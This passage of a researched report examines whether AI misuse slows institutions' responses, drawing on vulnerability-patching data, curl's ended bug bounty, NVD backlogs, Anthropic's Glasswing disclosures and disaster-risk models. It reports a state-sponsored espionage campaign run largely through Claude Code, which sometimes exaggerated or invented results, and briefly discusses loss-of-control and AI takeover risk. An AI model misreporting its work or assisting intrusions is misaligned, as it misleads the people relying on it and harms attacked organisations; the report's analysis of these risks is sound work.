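There is much less evidence about newer AI tools. Blasiak recommends that police, universities and civil society test tools under controlled conditions in laboratories such as Amsterdam's Police AI Lab, but does not report how much time that lab's tools have saved. Kelley and colleagues' participants said that AI-written messages to counter extremist propaganda were at an early stage. For the exercise, one participant wrote a fictional story about police using a fake recording to break up a terrorist cell.

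A police force could learn more by recording how long its staff take, with and without a new tool, to identify a child or establish that no real child is shown. It would also have to count the tool's mistakes, because software that wrongly labelled a real photograph as synthetic might speed up the average case while leaving a child in danger. Until the tool's error rate is known, it is safer to use it to prioritise images for investigators than to exclude images from review.

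## Incident and backlog data from computer security

Computer-security teams already record many of the kinds of dates that police would need to measure response delay. When a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, is disclosed, it usually receives a dated entry in a public catalogue called CVE. Security companies run deliberately vulnerable computers that log attacks that exploit the flaw, and scanning software records when each machine gets the patch, the update that fixes it. During incident response, which is the work of investigating an intrusion, stopping it and restoring the affected systems, investigators can often work out from the victim's logs when the intruder arrived.

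The recorded date of a first attack may be too late, because attackers may exploit a flaw for months before anyone notices. The logs of the earliest activity may also be gone by then. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90.

### Exploitation, patching and detection times

Four companies collect the main data series. VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses that list. Mandiant, part of Google, investigates break-ins and publishes the results in M-Trends. Verizon pools data from many organisations, including Qualys, for its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Qualys makes scanning software, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion of its patching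 records. All four companies sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in customers worrying about slow responses.

| Measure | Previous figure | Latest figure | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of a flaw to its first known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | VulnCheck |
| Time to patch | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Detection of a flaw on a machine to its repair | 9 days | 9 days | Qualys |
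| Intrusion to detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) | Mandiant |

The figures are medians. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* calls Verizon's figure a median, although the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean.

VulnCheck's other figures show less sign of acceleration than the fall from 120 days to 80. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 23.6% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication in 2024, and 29% in 2025. In early 2026 the share was back down to 23.4%. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months and the number of newly exploited ones by only 10%, so an average new flaw was less likely to come under attack. But Rapid7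 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few extreme cases can produce this average. If attackers exploit one flaw 3 days after its patch, another 6 days after and a third 30 days before, the mean is (3 + 6 − 30) ÷ 3 = −7 days, even though two of the three patches came out before exploitation began.

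The Qualys figure held steady at nine days while the backlog grew. Organisations fixed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of flaws to fix grew faster. Cases involving flaws that attackers were known to exploit, with each affected machine counted separately, rose by 78% to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed a flaw as exploited, 35% of cases (184 million) were still open, up from 27% (about 80 million) a year earlier. Over four years, however, the share has fallen, since Abbasi's totals imply that it was about 45% when the series began. Abbasi concludes that extra staff cannot close the gap and recommends automated repair, which Qualys markets.

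Detection got slower in 2025 but remains much faster than it was a decade ago. *M-Trends 2026* gives a median detection time of 146 days for 2015. Part of the recent rise may reflect the mix of cases, because espionage and North Korean workers hired under false identities both took a median of 122 days to detect. Organisations also found 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%. Some attacks now leave almost no time to recheck an alert. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to another group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because they were installing the second group's software during the break-in.

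None of these series isolates the effect of AI. Verizon (2026) states that its data come from 2025 and predate the latest frontier models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* blames poor patching, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still began with basic human and system failures.

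### False reports and the end of curl's rewards

AI has had a more visible effect on the people who receive vulnerability reports. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026 in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project wrote in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

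Stenberg had tried milder measures first. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Bans achieved little because a banned person could open a new account the next day. These failures support the argument that limits on requests work only if a service can identify the senders.

Curl is one of the clearest cases of adversarial flooding, because people sent invented reports for money and the team lost working time to them. However, some senders probably believed what a chatbot had told them, and AI also helped honest researchers. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, cites Stenberg's estimate that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports led to fixes. The public accounts don't show how much the false reports delayed genuine ones.

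### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The US standards agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which it calls a key piece of the country's cybersecurity infrastructure (*National Vulnerability Database*). Its analysts add details to CVE entries, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, so that security teams can decide what to patch first. Delays in this work slow triage in many other organisations.

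NIST (2026) reports that vulnerability submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. Analysts processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the backlog grew from around 17,000 entries in August 2024 to 25,000 in March 2025. *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

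In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every security flaw and began giving priority to those it considers most critical. It moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, so the official queue will look shorter although nobody has analysed those entries. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some dangerous flaws, and lets users request an analysis by email. The most urgent entries were probably little affected, because analysts had always put known exploited flaws first.

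This backlog began in early 2024, when models were still poor at finding flaws, so AI did not start it. Some of the growth in the catalogue comes from more thorough record-keeping. Garrity, for example, links a jump in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms that began issuing many more entries for WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. AI may account for more of the increase in 2026, but NIST's notice does not break submissions down by how people found the flaws.

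### Real flaws that wait for a fix

Accurate reports create work too, because somebody has to write a patch. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also ran its own scans of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

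| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Not all 4,458 need a patch, because some reports are duplicates or concern flaws that maintainers have good reason not to fix. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers have had little time to patch the most recently reported flaws. Still, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

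Anthropic's own review was also a bottleneck. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94.2%. A confirmed flaw may still be unimportant. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws assessed by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is rated high or critical, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide which flaws to handle first.

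The problem is probably worse when no person checks the findings first. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a free scanner that sends results directly to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that the reports maintainers receive from language models have improved from "mostly slop" to high quality. But curl's team rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is a single, heavily examined program, so other projects may get better results.

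People disagree about how badly repair is going. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, while adding nearly 12,000 findings. But VulnCheck relies on a public ledger that marked 217 flaws as fixed, whereas the count of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 in the same period, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and accepted only part of it. Even by the dashboard's higher count, reports arrive much faster than patches.

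Unpatched flaws become more dangerous if other people can find them too. Findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are increasingly discovering the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before making them public, instead of 90. The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the flaws anyway, but they put more pressure on volunteers who are already behind. Anthropic plans to supply a patch or workaround where it can, and to allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

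Few of these flaws have been seen in attacks so far. VulnCheck counted 442 published CVE entries from Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help, attackers had exploited 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. These counts cover only published flaws, many of which already have patches. They can't show whether attackers have privately found some of the thousands that are still unpatched.

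### Criminals and spies who use AI

Developers' reports give a partial view of how attackers use AI. Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 threat actors whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by the security blogger jcmunera (2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it is weak evidence about those who hid better or used another company's model. Mandiant has also found malware that queries a language model while running to help it avoid detection.

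The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work.

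Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, its staff worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The full response delay was longer, because the ten days cover only the investigation.

This case supports the concern that automation lets a few people attack many targets at once. It also shows that automation can leave evidence, because the attackers' instructions passed through Anthropic's systems. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would not leave those records with a developer.

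### Defenders with the same models

Defenders have reported some large gains. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed 14 as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. With the later Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with the same model and judged its false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

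Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can respond to outside reports. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard by November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's claim about fixes to its own systems. Anthropic sells these tools and supplied most of the figures, which count repairs rather than prevented attacks. It does say that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

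Restricted access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that many companies would soon develop one. By October it had reorganised defenders' access into three tiers, according to Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The head start helps only if users also install the patches, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw in the old version. Nobody has measured how many attacks the head start prevented.

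### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between attack and response probably widened in 2025, since organisations took longer to patch known flaws and slightly longer to notice intruders. The trend for 2026 is unknown because, although VulnCheck's exploitation data run to June, the patching and detection figures stop at the end of 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The 2026 backlogs show that people are finding flaws faster than maintainers fix them, which gives attackers more opportunities, but the number of early attacks has not risen to match. AI's share of any change in the gap is also unknown.

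When AI makes one step easier, the backlog moves to the next step that needs human judgement, as it did for curl's volunteers and the firms checking Anthropic's findings. Of the findings in this section, this is the most likely to apply to police and courts.

Repairs are much easier to scale up in software than in law enforcement, because one patch can protect millions of computers while a conviction stops one offender or group. If AI eventually closes the gap in software, courts and police may therefore benefit much less.

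Security teams can also postpone work more easily than police can. NIST set its backlog aside without abandoning any particular victim, but a police force that marked every old fraud report "Not Scheduled" would leave thousands of victims without help.

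## Scenarios and risk estimates for large-scale disaster

Nobody has recorded a large-scale disaster that happened because AI misuse slowed an institution down, so judgements about the risk rely on scenarios and on estimates based on little data. If institutions respond slowly, a single harm could grow too fast for them ever to contain, or many smaller harms could weaken them over years until an ordinary shock, such as a bank failure or a severe flu season, overwhelms them.

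Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh's decisive cases involve a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal of its own, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A pandemic or cyberattack that a person starts on purpose could be just as abrupt, but the police would have some chance of stopping that person first.

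### A harm that outruns containment

A pandemic is the clearest example of the fast route. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) argues that a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antiviral drugs. A new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, if scientists can develop one at all. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of Covid infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. Even the most ambitious vaccine programmes aim for approval in 100 days.

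A deliberate outbreak could leave institutions less time to respond than a natural one, because it could start in several places at once. If infections double every three days, an outbreak that begins with ten times as many cases reaches any given size about ten days sooner.

The "delay" in Esvelt's title means keeping dangerous information and materials out of attackers' reach for longer, which would give governments time to build detection and defence. For detection, Esvelt proposes routinely sequencing the genetic material in samples without deciding in advance what to look for. For defence, he proposes better protective equipment for essential workers and lighting that destroys germs in the air. Both defences work before a vaccine exists, so the response does not have to wait for vaccine development, its slowest step.

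Esvelt's argument also suggests that fabricated reports would do the most damage by delaying detection. If a vaccine would come too late even on schedule, waiting another month for it might change little, but losing a few days at the start, while officials decide whether an outbreak is real, could do far more harm.

The timing argument doesn't depend on AI. AI matters here mainly because it could increase the number of people able to make an attempt. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The report adds that nobody knows how far such results translate into real danger, because a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Esvelt considers the worst outcome neither inevitable nor especially likely, but thinks even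 a tiny chance of it is too high.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom extends the worry to technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some people would have used the bomb.

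His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
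- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

Under this hypothesis, the enforcement models are incomplete because they cover only offenders whom the threat of punishment can deter. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction regardless of the consequences, which implies at least 8,000 people worldwide. Even guaranteed punishment would not deter them, so the state would have to stop them between their first visible preparations and the attack. Bostrom notes that whether this is feasible depends on how long preparation takes, how easy it is to observe, and whether it looks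 different from innocent behaviour.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. The hypothesis is also hard to test because it gives no date. However many years pass without a catastrophic technology, one could still appear in the next decade. An affordable defence can also remove a vulnerability, so slow institutions are most dangerous after a destructive capability spreads and before a defence against it does.

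### Slow erosion and an ordinary shock

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated disinformation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals routinely break into household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation deepen social divisions and hamper efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

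Losing power on three continents, the trigger in this scenario, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed.

Suppose an emergency service can handle 100 cases a day and normally receives 80. A storm brings 15 extra cases a day for 30 days, and the service copes. Over the next few years, AI-assisted fraud raises the normal load to 85 cases a day, and the extra work of checking evidence cuts capacity to 90. An identical storm would now leave 10 cases a day unhandled, creating a backlog of 300. Afterwards, the service could clear only five of these a day, so it would need 60 days to catch up. Another storm within those 60 days would add to the backlog before it was cleared.

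Institutions also depend on each other to recover. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work (cited in Bengio et al.). A court with plenty of judges could similarly stall if the police were too overloaded to send it evidence.

The last step, from widespread dysfunction to permanent collapse, is the weakest. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly Covid's effects spread. This connectedness explains why damage would spread but not why it would be permanent, and most of the economies that Covid disrupted around the world recovered.

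Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and recommends better monitoring, including simulations and early warning signs. The paper does not specify how high the critical thresholds are, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the accumulative hypothesis.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, describes a state that becomes too weak to govern. It builds on the idea, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. Highly capable AI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state enough power to watch and control everyone, or by making citizens and companies so powerful that the state loses its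 legitimacy and its ability to govern them. The paper calls the second outcome an "absent Leviathan".

AI could impair institutions without any dramatic attack. If courts took ten years to settle a dispute that AI agents had created in a second, companies might turn to private arbitrators, and people who could not afford one might have no remedy. Honest users could cause much of this change, although antisocial actors would benefit from it.

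### The terms of a risk estimate

An estimate for the fast route needs five quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to start a spreading harm, how fast the harm grows, how response times vary, and the size at which containment becomes impossible. In the simplest version,

disasters per year = attempts per year × chance of success × chance of missing the deadline.

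The deadline depends on the growth rate and the point of no return:

deadline = doubling time × log₂(size at the point of no return ÷ starting size).

A harm that starts with 10 cases, doubles every three days and becomes uncontainable at 1,000 cases has to double about 6.6 times, which takes 20 days. If response times follow an exponential distribution, in which most responses are quick and a few are very slow, the chance of missing the deadline is

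e^(−deadline ÷ mean response time).

If the mean response time is 5 days, the chance of failure is e^(−4), or 1.8%. If it is 10 days, the chance is e^(−2), or 13.5%, which is more than seven times as high. If there were one attempt a year and one in ten started the harm, doubling the mean response time from 5 to 10 days would raise the expected frequency of disaster from about once in 550 years to once in 74.

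Faster growth in harm has the same effect as a slower response. If the harm doubled every day and a half, the deadline would fall to 10 days, and an institution that takes 5 days on average to respond would again miss it 13.5% of the time. An attacker who both sped up the harm and slowed the response would raise the chance of missing the deadline to 37%.

These results depend heavily on the shape of the response-time distribution. In the table, the deadline stays at 20 days and only how response times vary around the mean changes.

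| Pattern of response times | Chance of missing, mean 5 days | Chance of missing, mean 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| Four equal steps in a row, each exponential | 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Nine cases in ten fast, one in ten 16 times slower | 5.4% | 7.9% |

Doubling the mean adds relatively little risk for the institution in the third row, because most of its risk already comes from its rare slow cases. It would gain more from finding out why one case in ten gets stuck. The institution in the second row is much safer, but doubling its mean multiplies its risk several hundred times.

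The formula also treats its terms as independent, but an intelligent attacker would try to make them depend on each other. For example, sending an institution thousands of false reports on the day of an attack would slow its response, so an estimate based on its average response time would understate the risk.

| Term | Where data exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Incident databases and AI developers' reports of misuse | Attempts that nobody noticed, and nearly all attempts at mass harm |
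| Chance of success | Investigations of cyberattacks; tests of AI on laboratory problems | How far skill in a test carries over to a real attempt |
| Growth rate | Past epidemics and computer worms | The growth rate of a new harm |
| Response times | Patching and detection times in computer security | The time to the first effective action in most other fields |
| Point of no return | Hardly any | A measured threshold for almost any institution |

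The point of no return is hard even to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, face a similar problem in classifying ways that people could lose control of AI. They rate each scenario on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Their middle category covers events that cause great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. Loss of control is a different danger from misuse, but separating the two ratings is useful for both, because a severe harm such as a terrorist bombing can be over quickly, and a mild one such as a minor computer worm may be almost impossible to eradicate. Estimates of the risk that delay leads to disaster should focus on harms that are both severe and hard to interrupt.

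### What experts have estimated

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about whether loss of control over AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. They disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is how to get from demonstrated AI capabilities to an estimate of risk. They also say it is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more.

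Surveys have produced risk estimates, but their questions differ so much that the estimates are hard to compare. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2025, it published a survey of specialists in biosecurity and biology.

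| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | By 2100, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same event | About 2% |
| Biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | People cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | 0.3% a year |

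The experts in the 2025 survey raised their estimate to 1.5% a year assuming AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Given o3's test result, the higher figure now seems more relevant. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is more than 10,000 times lower than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the 1.5% estimate is a poor guide to the chance of the worst outcomes.

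None of these questions isolates the effect of a delayed response. An expert who answered 5% might have assumed that institutions would respond as quickly as today, or that AI would already have crippled them. The 2025 survey asked about safeguards, and the median expert thought that controls on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Those measures work by preventing an attack, so the answer doesn't show how much a faster response would help.

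A better survey would ask experts for two probabilities of the same disaster, one if the first effective response took as long as it does now and one if it took twice as long. The difference would show how much they think delay matters, even if they disagreed about the overall level of risk.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will not soon overwhelm institutions. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence of safety. If Narayanan and Kapoor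 are right, institutions will have time to adjust.

A request for an AI model to write a polite email to a company's accountant often looks the same whether it comes from a colleague or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to act after the model has produced its output, as email filters and bank checks do, and they point out that defenders can use AI too. They favour resilience over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think restriction would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

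This position fits much of the evidence on everyday harm. Courts and regulators have coped with AI-written text so far, though their queues have grown, and banks can block a payment without knowing whether the request involved AI.

Slow adoption of AI doesn't restrain everyone equally. Schneier gives the example of a bank robber who could use a getaway car before the police had adopted cars. If institutions take ten years to adopt AI and offenders take one, offenders have a nine-year lead. That lead would be tolerable for most fraud but could be disastrous for an engineered pandemic.

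### Adaptation: avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also want society to become better at living with dangerous capabilities, but are less confident that it will have enough time. They argue that restricting AI models will become less effective as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, and people can remove or evade safeguards.

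Adaptation means reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three types, which act at successive points between a harmful use and its final impact. One of their examples is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure.

| Type | Purpose | Examples for an attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
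| Avoid | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists across borders; better detection of intruders |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

Remedies can compensate for a slow response. If a hospital has backup power for a week, engineers can take several days to restart the grid without its patients dying for lack of electricity. In the risk formula, backup power extends the deadline. If the mean response time stays at 10 days, extending the deadline from 20 days to 30 cuts the chance of missing it from 13.5% to 5%.

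Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They recommend that AI companies release their most advanced models in stages, so that others have time to prepare. They do not claim that their example measures are the best, or estimate how likely attacks are.

### When there is no time to learn

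Societies usually improve their defences after something has gone wrong. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths over many years with speed limits and safety campaigns, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Such gradual improvement offers little protection against a harm that causes a disaster the first time it happens and is over within weeks.

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create challenges faster than institutions can respond, and that some harms could do permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly. Their approach still works in such cases, but only for measures prepared in advance. For example, a city can install backup power and rehearse restarting its grid before an attack, but an inquiry afterward would come too late.

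Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to defend here, because it relies on institutions learning while a technology spreads slowly. They could reply that resilience doesn't require predicting the exact threat. Cleaner indoor air would help against natural flu as well as an engineered virus, so a government could justify it without believing Esvelt's scenario. They could also argue that harms with no warning at all are rare. Covid gave governments a lot of information about how they would handle a worse pandemic.

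Governments may not act on such information. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures after the destruction of a few cities, but thinks that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. One fund that Microsoft and OpenAI set up for societal resilience has $2 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, so a lack of money may become less of an obstacle than not knowing which measures work.

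The slow route leaves more time to learn, which suits both positions, but erosion can also damage the ability to learn. A government cannot easily fix a failing service if officials have hidden the backlog or the public no longer believes official statistics.

### The danger of restoring speed

Governments could also try to make institutions faster by giving them more power. Bostrom's most extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers can send police or a drone if the wearer does something suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He presents it to illustrate what stopping every attack might require, and says he leaves out most of the arguments against it.

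Even accurate surveillance would flag huge numbers of innocent people. Suppose a system identified all 8,000 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million group and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every dangerous one. Investigating them all would also overwhelm the police, defeating the purpose of the surveillance.

The people in charge of the system could deliberately abuse it. Kasirzadeh notes that democratic governments have already misused spyware, citing the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI that helps governments analyse large amounts of data could enable surveillance and social control.

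Surveillance and the loss of trust it causes also help weaken society in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. A government that adopted surveillance to prevent a sudden disaster could therefore make a gradual one more likely. In Bullock, Hammond and Krier's terms, it would avoid the absent Leviathan by moving towards the despotic one. Hanson likewise warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

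Emergency powers carry a similar risk, because a leader can exaggerate a threat or keep the powers after it has passed. An antisocial actor could also fake an emergency to provoke a damaging overreaction. Expiry dates and independent review reduce these dangers, though review takes time. Acting before review is easiest to justify when a mistake can be easily undone, as when a bank wrongly holds a payment for 24 hours. It is harder to justify when the mistake would be irreversible, such as a year of wrongful imprisonment.
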